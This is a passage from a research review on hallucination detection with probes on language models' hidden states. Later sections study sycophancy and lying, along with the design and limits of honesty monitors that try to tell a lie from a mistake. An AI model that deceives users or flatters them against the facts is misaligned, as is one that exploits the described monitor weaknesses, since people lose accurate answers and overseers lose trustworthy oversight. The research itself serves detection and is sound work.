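This result is unsurprising, because any weighted sum of differences between layers is also a weighted sum of the states at those layers. Suppose DRIFT's logistic regression gives a weight of 2 to one entry of the difference between layers 56 and 48. A regression on the states can do the same by giving that entry a weight of 2 at layer 56 and −2 at layer 48. The only DRIFT inputs this doesn't cover are the six lengths and six cosine similarities, which make up 12 of its 49,164 inputs. Differences could still help guide a classifier trained on few examples, but here they didn't. Concatenation did this well even though it used only three of DRIFT's four layers.

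The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of layers. On HaluBench, a probe on a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.741 at 20 percent of the depth and 0.898 at 85 percent. Using all four of DRIFT's layers raised the AUROC to 0.915.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found an even smaller benefit from extra layers. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best single layer had an average AUROC of 0.952, and averaging the outputs of probes on five well-chosen layers gave 0.954. The middle layer, chosen without a search, reached 0.941, and the last layer reached 0.918. The probes were tested on prepared answers, so these results are better evidence of how the probes compare with each other than of how well any of them would work on a model's own answers.

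The best layer varies by model and dataset, and finding it normally means training a probe on every layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead choose it from the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby states differ. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. The estimate uses the ratio of each state's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, the natural logarithm of this ratio averages 1/d, so an average of 0.1 means about 10 dimensions.

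The intrinsic dimension tends to peak once in the middle layers and again near the output. Wang and colleagues use the layer at the first peak, unless the dimension rises above that peak within the next seven layers. Across five question-answering datasets, a probe on the chosen layer had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, close to the results from the best layer. Entropy over sampled answers reached only 0.58 and 0.67, respectively.

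Picking the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss did about as well on these questions (0.73 and 0.85), so the new rule's main benefit there was speed. On summaries, the new rule was better by 0.02 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral. The study shows that a single middle layer is a strong baseline, and that finding a good one takes about ten seconds once the hidden states are available. It included no detector that follows the path, so whether the path adds anything remains open.

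The best layer can also depend on the language. *Beyond the Final Layer* measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3, the gap at the last layer was 4.6 percentage points in English but averaged 23.1 points across fourteen other languages. In English, the gap shrank steadily through to the last layer. For most other languages, it was smallest in the late middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32, and grew again towards the output. This is probably because training mostly on English affects the last layers most. These results concern calibration, not the ranking of answers, but they also favour choosing a suitable layer, which requires some labelled answers in each language.

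### A dataset the detector has not seen

Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The AUROC averaged 0.50 over these thirty combinations. Only two exceeded 0.60, and the best was 0.725, when DRIFT was trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Training on RAGTruth and testing on HaluBench gave 0.307, so the detector tended to rate correct answers as less reliable than errors.

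A detector trained on prepared answers can fail on answers the model writes itself, even if the questions stay the same. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* identified the direction in the hidden states that separates right from wrong prepared answers to TruthfulQA. A probe trained on the prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the direction scored only 0.477 on the model's own answers. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the first. A detector for a deployed model therefore needs training examples that the model wrote, and a high score on prepared answers is poor evidence that it will work.

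### Inconsistencies and the likely reply

*PARALLAX* is a preprint, and its text and tables disagree in several places. The text gives every method a score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. But the main table lists 0.78 for a detector that measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for one called PRISM. If the 0.78 is right, the researchers are wrong to describe RAGTruth as unsolved.

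They also say the text baseline is at chance on freely generated answers, which they say include HaluBench. But the baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording may explain part of the 0.91 that DRIFT and SAPLMA scored there.

DRIFT's own results change from table to table, even when it is trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Main results | Table of confidence checks | Transfer table |
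|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | – | 0.60 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The 0.64 on HaluEval might come from the rerun with freely generated answers, but that wouldn't explain the lower figure on HaluBench. The transfer results are therefore the least reliable part of the study. The comparison of DRIFT, SAPLMA and concatenation is more reliable because it covers twelve models, with similar results on nearly all of them.

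Researchers whose methods did badly could object that Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test those methods as published. The clearest case is HalluShift, whose published version compares layers across the whole model, using both hidden states and attention outputs. It measures cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution's probability would have to move to match another's. A trained two-layer network then combines these measures with features of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability in the answer.

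The version in the comparison uses one cosine distance and no training. Reversing the sign would change its HaluBench score from 0.31 to 0.69, and training would do this automatically. The preprint also mentions a rerun with corrected official code, but this is hard to reconcile with its description of the method.

This reply seems right, because the poor results are evidence against using a single untrained distance but only weak evidence about the full HalluShift. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* has a similar limitation. It gives the ICR Probe an average AUROC of 0.58, far below the results in the probe's original paper, and acknowledges that it tested such methods outside the setting they were designed for. But the reply doesn't show that the path matters. The full HalluShift also uses labels and token probabilities, so its good results could come from those. Only a test that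 removes the layer features and keeps everything else would show whether the layer features contribute.

### Whose uncertainty does the probe read?

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) detects errors without using the hidden states of the model that made them. A second model, the observer, reads a source passage, a question and the finished response. A logistic regression then predicts errors from the observer's hidden states at one middle layer, averaged over the response. On RAGTruth, where DRIFT and SAPLMA scored below 0.5, this probe had an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers.

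The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled responses, whereas the tests of DRIFT used 400, far fewer than DRIFT's 49,164 inputs. A probe with too many inputs can memorise its training data. With the full hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B, the observer probe had an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its training responses but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the states to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894, and stronger regularisation worked equally well. The near-chance results on RAGTruth are therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

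The observer probe also passed several of the checks above. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881. A text-only detector fine-tuned to find unsupported passages reached 0.864, which was 0.03 below the best probe. Asking the observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though the researchers tried just one prompt. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions but 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries.

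In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 models to build a probe on a separate observer. Rathmayr and colleagues, whose work came later, say they know of no earlier probe of this kind. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues tested theirs on stories whose last sentence might contradict the rest, such as one in which a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a measure of word overlap.

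An observer probe measures whether the observer represents the response as supported by the passage. It can't measure the writer's uncertainty, because it doesn't use the writer's hidden states. If the passage gives Canberra as the capital and the response says Sydney, the observer can register the conflict whether the writer was unsure, misinformed or lying.

A probe on the writer's own states may work the same way. A model processes each token of its answer after choosing it, so its later states can represent a conflict that its states didn't represent before the choice. In the RAGTruth tests of DRIFT, the model was probably an observer too, because the dataset's labelled responses come from six models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and none of them is among the twelve that Hussain and Kantarcioglu studied.

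Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for information that only the answering model has. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using its hidden states at the end of the question. They then predicted the same model's correctness from another model's states. Over all the questions, the model's own states had no consistent advantage. One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other.

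On the factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own states did better. In a version of the test that included a larger rival model, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the layers. It appeared about 25 to 40 percent of the way through the model and grew with depth, which would be expected if the probe was detecting whether the model had retrieved the fact. There was no such advantage on maths. A small part of the signal therefore seems to be specific to the individual model, but only for facts.

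Showing that a path reflects the model's own uncertainty therefore requires a sixth comparison, which uses the same detector on a second model that reads the same text. If the first model's states predict errors no better than the second model's, the detector may be responding to the answer rather than to what the first model knows. It could still catch many false statements, but it couldn't show why the model made them. If the second model reads only the question and the answer "Sydney", the score is the same whether the first model was misinformed or lying.

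## Wrong answers produced the same way as right ones

A detector can pass every check on wording, topic and output probability and still respond to something other than truth. For example, it might detect whether the model retrieved anything about the subject of the question. Retrieval and true answers usually occur together, so a test on a mixture of ordinary errors can't show which one the detector responds to. Retrieval occurs with a false answer when the model recalls something it learned about the subject but uses it to answer the wrong question.

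### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked parts of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, while each completed about 1,200 facts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). The account has three stages:

1. In the early layers, the feed-forward steps enrich the hidden state of the subject's last token with related information. When the researchers decoded this state for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top words included Marvel, Avenger and Stark.
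2. In the middle layers, attention passes information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the question asks for.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. The second and third stages overlap, because in about 70 percent of predictions the attention heads themselves picked out the right attribute. Models also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, factual associations depend more on attention than on the feed-forward steps.

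Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their account leaves open whether wrong answers go through the same stages.

### Two kinds of hallucination

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce some wrong answers the same way as right ones. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this link to say correctly that Obama worked in Chicago, or to say wrongly that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. (The paper's own example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught law there but studied elsewhere.) Cheang and colleagues call the false birthplace an associated hallucination. If the model guesses that Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, was born in Portland, they call that an unassociated hallucination.

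Cheang and colleagues asked both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They blocked attention to the tokens for the person's name and measured how far the output distribution moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They called an error associated if this shift was larger than the average shift for the model's correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. If that average were 0.4 bits, an error with a shift of 0.5 bits would be associated.

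LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16 percent of its errors were associated. Mistral's share was 14 percent. The researchers trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers. The table shows the AUROCs of these detectors and of two simple scores.

| What the detector uses | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
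|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the last-token detector for LLaMA caught 60 percent of the associated hallucinations but flagged 32 percent of the correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, it caught 87 percent and flagged 8 percent of the correct answers. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

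Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82 percent of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28 percent of those that led to associated errors. It refused questions it had originally answered correctly about as often, at 29.5 percent. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33 percent.

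### How much follows from the sorting rule

The rule that sorts errors into associated and unassociated hallucinations uses the same attention pathway that the study later examines, so associated hallucinations will show strong attention from the last token to the subject by construction. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer other checks. When they corrupted the subject's hidden states, the output changed about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated ones. This check is not fully independent of the sorting rule, because the subject's states can affect the last token only through attention. Corrupting the last token's own states gave the same pattern.

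Two other checks don't depend on how far the output moves. The subject's hidden states were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5 percent smaller for unassociated ones in LLaMA's layers 10 to 15. The second check used the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the hidden states form separate groups. Unassociated hallucinations scored 0.40 against correct answers, and associated ones 0.002. These results are decent evidence that associated hallucinations resemble correct recall. But a probe could still find a difference, because two groups can overlap in nearly every direction of a 4,096-entry vector and differ in one.

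The sorting rule probably also selects confident errors. If a model spreads its probability over many names, blocking the subject may produce another broad spread and so only a small shift. A large shift is more likely when the model had put most of its probability on one name. This selection may partly explain why the answer's probability gave chance-level results. The probes' results of 0.57 to 0.69 are more informative, since they suggest that the hidden states contain a little information about correctness beyond the model's confidence.

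Wang, Dong and colleagues (*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, 2025) avoided the sorting problem by creating the associations themselves. They trained small models on profiles of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birthplace. At a strength of 0.9, about nine in ten people with a given surname share a birthplace, so a model may confidently give the same birthplace for the tenth. As the strength rose, detectors based on output probabilities, attention and hidden states all got worse. Refusal training also became less effective, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. Since only the strength of the association changed, the results are good evidence that learned associations cause the difficulty.

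The pattern was similar in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Wang and colleagues grouped answers to factual questions by how often the names in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than chance. This evidence is weaker because overlap is only a rough measure of what a model has learned to associate.

### Why popular subjects are harder

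Training text contains many statements about a famous person, so a model can form strong links between that person and several names, places and dates. When asked about a less familiar detail, the model may retrieve one of these instead of the correct answer. For an obscure person, the model often has nothing to retrieve.

Cheang and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 5 percent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated hallucinations and 94 percent were unassociated hallucinations. For the most popular subjects, 52 percent were correct, 14 percent were associated hallucinations and 34 percent were unassociated. Associated hallucinations therefore rose from about 1 percent of errors to 29 percent.

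This change alone would make a detector look worse on popular subjects. Suppose its AUROC is 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Its overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share of the errors, so it would be 0.93 for the least popular subjects and 0.86 for the most popular. The drop would not show up in a benchmark made up mostly of obscure people. A single detector may do worse than these figures, because mixing associated errors into the training data lowered LLaMA's AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

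Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 wrong answers into wrong names, uncertain replies and irrelevant text, and found no clear link between popularity and the type of error. The model could recall every fact involved under another wording. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding about associated hallucinations, which concerns how much the answer depends on the subject.

### Confident errors that middle layers can detect

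A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it holds. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts but got wrong after a small change to the prompt, such as a request in a child's voice. They set the certainty threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers, and between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were still above it.

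These high-certainty hallucinations also tended to recur across prompts. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 28 percent (shared errors divided by all errors in either set), compared with 5 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. The study excluded wrong answers that the model treats as true, so high-certainty hallucinations are a different category from associated ones, although a single error can belong to both.

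*HACK*, a later paper by Simhi and colleagues, tested whether detectors could catch such errors. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers. Methods based on the output's certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general. A linear probe on layer 15 did only slightly worse on them, and training it on more confident errors improved it further. So a middle layer separates some of these errors from correct answers.

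*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Entropy over the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, as expected when the samples always agree. Probes on the hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. On a set of science questions, the number of repeated errors stayed stable or rose slightly with model size while the number of other errors fell, so repeated errors may become relatively more important in larger models.

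These probes probably did better than those of Cheang and colleagues for two reasons. First, trivia and science questions cover many topics, so a probe can learn which topics the model gets wrong. When Tan and colleagues tested their probes on a different dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. Second, Tan and colleagues chose the best layer on validation data, whereas Cheang and colleagues used the last layer for their last-token probe. A probe on a middle layer might therefore detect associated hallucinations somewhat better than the published figures suggest.

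Adding a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Models often differ in which errors they repeat. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen repeated one. As with the observer probes, though, this improvement doesn't show that the first model's path contains the missing information.

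The best direct result for the path itself comes from Jiang and colleagues. They trained a simple classifier on the output word's probability at every layer, decoded with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it separated right from wrong answers with 88 percent accuracy, even though the model held all the facts. However, almost half of the errors they sampled were uncertain or irrelevant replies. A classifier could detect many of these because the model named no answer, which is much easier than telling one named city from another, such as Honolulu from Chicago.

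### Truth, recall or familiarity?

Recognizing a subject (familiarity) is different from retrieving something learned about it (recall). Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions for familiarity in the middle layers of Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many directions, with only a few active at once. One direction was active for known players, films, cities and songs, and another for unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar subjects, and could make it refuse one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a player who didn't exist.

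The model therefore uses a familiarity signal to decide whether to answer. But that signal can't distinguish "Obama was born in Honolulu" from "Obama was born in Chicago", since Obama is familiar either way. Familiarity also explains much of the probes' success at detecting unassociated hallucinations. In the tests on LLaMA, Wikipedia page views alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe.

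Probes also use information from the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models and checked whether a probe's prediction changed. For well-known subjects, the prediction tended to depend on the question. For obscure ones, it often stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question, so in those cases it was based on the answer alone.

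In the cases that depended on the question, swapping in a different subject often changed the probe's output from "right" to "wrong". This shows that the probe is sensitive to whether the question and answer belong together, but not that it detects truth, because a randomly chosen subject usually has no link to the answer. A harder test would keep the subject and change the relation, for example from "worked in" to "was born in".

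Scores based on the geometry of the hidden states have a similar weakness. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that two such detectors identified irrelevant answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. On the most severe factual errors, the best detector reached 0.92 in mathematics but only 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting, and all of them did worse on milder errors.

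The signal is mainly evidence of recall, and much of it comes from the model's familiarity with the subject. The hidden states probably contain some further information about truth, since probes still beat chance on associated and repeated errors, but this information is weak and may partly reflect the topic. A low error score for "Obama was born in Chicago" would be good evidence that the model has learned a link between Obama and Chicago, but poor evidence that he was born there. Checking the claim requires an outside source. Such checks matter most for well-known subjects, where more of the errors come from real associations.

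## Telling a lie from a mistake

An outside source can show that an answer is false, but not whether it is a lie or a mistake. To identify a lie, an honesty monitor has to show that the model internally represented the right answer but gave a different one. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer is a lie only if the model internally represented Canberra as the capital.

The path through the layers seems well suited to detecting lies, because a monitor might find Canberra in the middle layers before Sydney replaces it. But ordinary recall failures can look the same. When a model got a fact wrong without being asked to mislead, Jiang and colleagues sometimes found the correct word ranked first at a middle layer. A monitor therefore has to tell lies from mistakes, which usually differ in two ways at once.

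| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to mislead | Usually an honest answer | Hallucination |
| Instruction or motive to mislead | Lie | False answer from ignorance |

Lies differ from hallucinations in that the model could have answered correctly and was given a reason to mislead. A classifier that separates the two may therefore only be detecting an instruction in the prompt. A stricter test would give the model the same reason to mislead on every question, then compare its false answers to questions it can answer correctly with its false answers to questions it can't.

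### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

The clearest evidence that later layers can replace a right answer with a wrong one comes from prompts with misleading examples. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task and then a new item. Some prompts had the right labels, while others had consistently swapped labels, so that every vegetable was labelled a sport, for example. The researchers then decoded every layer with the logit lens.

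In the early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. From a certain layer onwards, it rose with the right labels and fell with the swapped ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The table shows the average accuracy over 14 datasets, adjusted for each model's bias towards particular labels.

| Model | Swapped labels, all layers | Swapped labels, late layers removed | Right labels, all layers | Right labels, late layers removed |
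|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The swapped labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and removing every layer after the 16th recovered 10 of them. Its accuracy was still about 18 points lower than with the right labels, so the middle layers produced the right answer only some of the time. The gains for the other two models are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 1.5 points per figure.

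Halawi and colleagues found five attention heads in the late layers of GPT-J that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them into the prediction. Removing these heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels by 39 percent on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. DoLa is based on the assumption that late layers add facts. Here they added false labels, so DoLa would tend to amplify the error.

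This experiment doesn't represent lying well, though. A model that follows swapped labels may be doing the task as the examples define it. Stopping early also improved accuracy on most datasets even when the labels were correct. So a middle layer doing better than the last one isn't enough to show that the model was misled, let alone that it is deceiving anyone.

### Sycophancy, where the right answer may never appear

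Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Seven models of similar size, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the wrong opinion 64 percent of the time on average.

The researchers used the logit lens to score the four options at each layer, then rescaled the scores:

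decision score(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If options A to D have scores of 1, 5, 4 and 2, the decision score is 1 for B, 0.75 for C and 0 for A. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decision scores with and without the user's opinion were similar in the first ten layers and separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead without the opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead with it.

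Halawi and colleagues found that the right answer rises and then falls through the layers, but Wang and colleagues report that when the prompt contains an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Wang and colleagues' results are averages, so the right answer may still rise and fall on some questions. But a monitor that searches the middle layers for a suppressed right answer would often find nothing. The evidence that the model could answer correctly comes from a second run without the opinion.

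They also tested for causation with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Copying the state from the neutral run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent, and copying in the opposite direction raised it to 47 percent. However, they patched Llama's last layer, layer 32. Only the final rescaling and the unembedding come after it, so replacing the state there largely replaces the answer and doesn't show where in the network the opinion took effect.

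Many sycophantic answers aren't lies, because the model had no right answer to give up. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded six models' answers without any suggestion, then suggested a different, wrong answer. In 23 of 24 combinations of model and prompt, the model adopted the suggestion more often when its original answer was wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B answered without reasoning first, it adopted the suggestion on 51 percent of the questions it had got right and 73 percent of those it had got wrong. A monitor that treated every sycophantic answer as a lie would misclassify the ones where the model's original answer was already wrong.

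### Does the override disappear in larger models?

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for a late override in three models of very different sizes. The prompts gave a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model favoured one reply over its opposite, then calculated the gap between the averages for trials where the model correctly disagreed and trials where it gave in.

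| Model | Largest gap | Where | Gap at last layer | Excess over last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12 | Layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60 | Layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86 | Layer 80 of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey interprets the excess in the two smaller models as a sign that they move towards the right answer before later layers override it. On this interpretation, the override in the 70-billion-parameter model would be spread over many layers, with no separate stage for the lens to detect.

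The gap can't establish this, because it compares two groups of trials. Suppose a middle layer favours disagreement by 12 points in the trials where the model goes on to disagree, and favours agreement by 8 points in the sycophantic trials. The gap is 20 points, even though the model already favours the wrong reply at that layer in the sycophantic trials. Three models from three families are also too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. The result does show that a rule based on a mid-layer peak would find nothing in the largest model.

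Other evidence suggests that models do register the error. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how much their output changed when the user's opinion was wrong instead of right. Pandey also ranked the heads, using different questions, by how much their output changed between true and false statements. Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads appeared in both rankings. For Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the top 72 heads appeared in both, compared with about one expected by chance.

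Switching off heads gave less consistent results. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69 to 70 percent). In Qwen3-8B, doing the same lowered sycophancy by 61 points. Accuracy there stayed at 50 percent, which is chance, so it can't show that the model's factual judgement survived.

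A probe provides stronger evidence. Pandey trained it to detect whether a user's opinion was wrong, then tested it on whether separate statements were false. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, agreed with the wrong opinion every time in another of Pandey's tests, so its hidden states seem to distinguish true claims from false ones even though it accepts both. But the probe could also be detecting how closely an answer is associated with the question, in which case it would miss hallucinations that resemble recall.

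This suggests a monitor that flags an answer when the model endorses a claim that its hidden states represent as false. Unlike a search for a mid-layer peak, such a monitor would check both halves of the definition of a lie. Pandey doesn't consider the probe ready for this, because a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with few false alarms.

### A true-false direction that rotates

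In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied lying in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main example, whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true or false. One prompt called the model a helpful assistant, and 156 differently worded prompts told it to lie.

The factuality direction at each layer is the difference between the average hidden state for the true statements and the average for the false ones. It was computed separately for the honest prompt and the lying prompts, and the two results were compared by cosine similarity.

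Suppose hidden states have two entries and the honest direction is (2, 0) at every layer. If the lying direction is also (2, 0) at an early layer, their similarity is 1. If the lying direction becomes (0, 2) at a middle layer and (−2, 0) at a late one, the similarity falls to 0 and then to −1. Llama's directions roughly followed this pattern: they were nearly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9 of 32, and were nearly opposite by the late layers.

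Yang and colleagues define the amount of rotation as the largest drop in similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the similarity is 0.9 at layer 8 and −0.6 at layer 28, and no other pair of layers shows a bigger drop, the rotation is 1.5.

The researchers measured it in three more tasks. In the sycophancy task, they prompted the model to agree with a user who stated a wrong opinion. In the hallucination task, they gave no such instruction and compared questions the model answered correctly in at least eight of ten attempts with questions it got wrong at least eight times. In the spatial task, which had nothing to do with truth, Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. For this task, the researchers measured the direction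 between left and right.

| Task | Average rotation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The p-value is the share of 10,000 random label shuffles that produced at least as much rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the direction rotates in lying, sycophancy and the spatial task, and that hallucination has no such stable pattern. Their test doesn't fully support this contrast, because the rotation in hallucination was statistically significant, though smaller, while the rotation in sycophancy was no larger than shuffled labels would often produce.

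The paper gives a good reason not to rely on the rotation to detect hallucination. On questions the model got wrong, the true and false statements formed less distinct groups, with curved shapes in the later layers, so a single direction described them poorly. How well the groups separate may therefore be a better sign of knowledge than the rotation. However, the hallucination task compares different questions, whereas the lying task compares the same statements under different prompts, so some of the contrast could come from the questions.

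Part of the rotation also follows from the answers the model gives. Near the output, the hidden state must encode the word the model is about to write. After a true statement, an honest model writes "True" and a lying one writes "False", so the direction between the two groups should reverse. A reversal is even more likely because the researchers kept only the trials where the model did as instructed.

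The earlier layers are more informative because nearly the same direction separated true from false statements there, whether or not the prompt told the model to lie. This is good evidence that the model represented the truth before it produced the lie. A monitor needs to detect this to tell a lie from a mistake, but this alone is not enough.

The spatial task shows that rotation alone isn't evidence of deceit. The model first represents where the plant is from Alice's point of view, then converts the answer to Bob's, and nobody is deceived. Fiction, role play and games where the player must say the opposite might produce the same pattern. A monitor that treated rotation as deceit could raise false alarms in all these cases.

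Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the rotation. They copied the average output of individual attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs. A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, changed the model's answer. Copying more of the top heads together increased both the change in the answer and the rotation, while copying random heads had almost no effect. The researchers say this points to a common cause but doesn't show that rotation causes lying. If the late direction mainly reflects the answer word, the rotation and the change in the answer would rise together anyway.

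### What the 90 percent classifier separates

A factuality direction is an average over many statements, so it can't identify a lie in a single answer. To detect one, Yang and colleagues projected each answer's hidden states onto three directions at every layer. The first ran from false to true statements, the second from lying to honest prompts, and the third from failed to successful lies. A lie failed if the prompt told the model to lie but the model gave the true answer. With 32 layers, this produces 96 numbers per answer.

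A logistic regression on these numbers classified answers as honest, successful lies or failed lies. It was right 90 percent of the time on new statements, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When the researchers also held out a fifth of the prompts, accuracy fell to 77 percent. Some of the classifier's accuracy therefore depends on the wording of particular prompts, but not all of it.

None of the three groups contains hallucinations, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure how well the classifier can tell a lie from a mistake. The prompt also helps the classifier. Failed lies, in which the model told the truth, still looked like successful lies along the direction between lying and honest prompts. That direction seems to reflect the instruction to lie, which anyone with the prompt could read directly.

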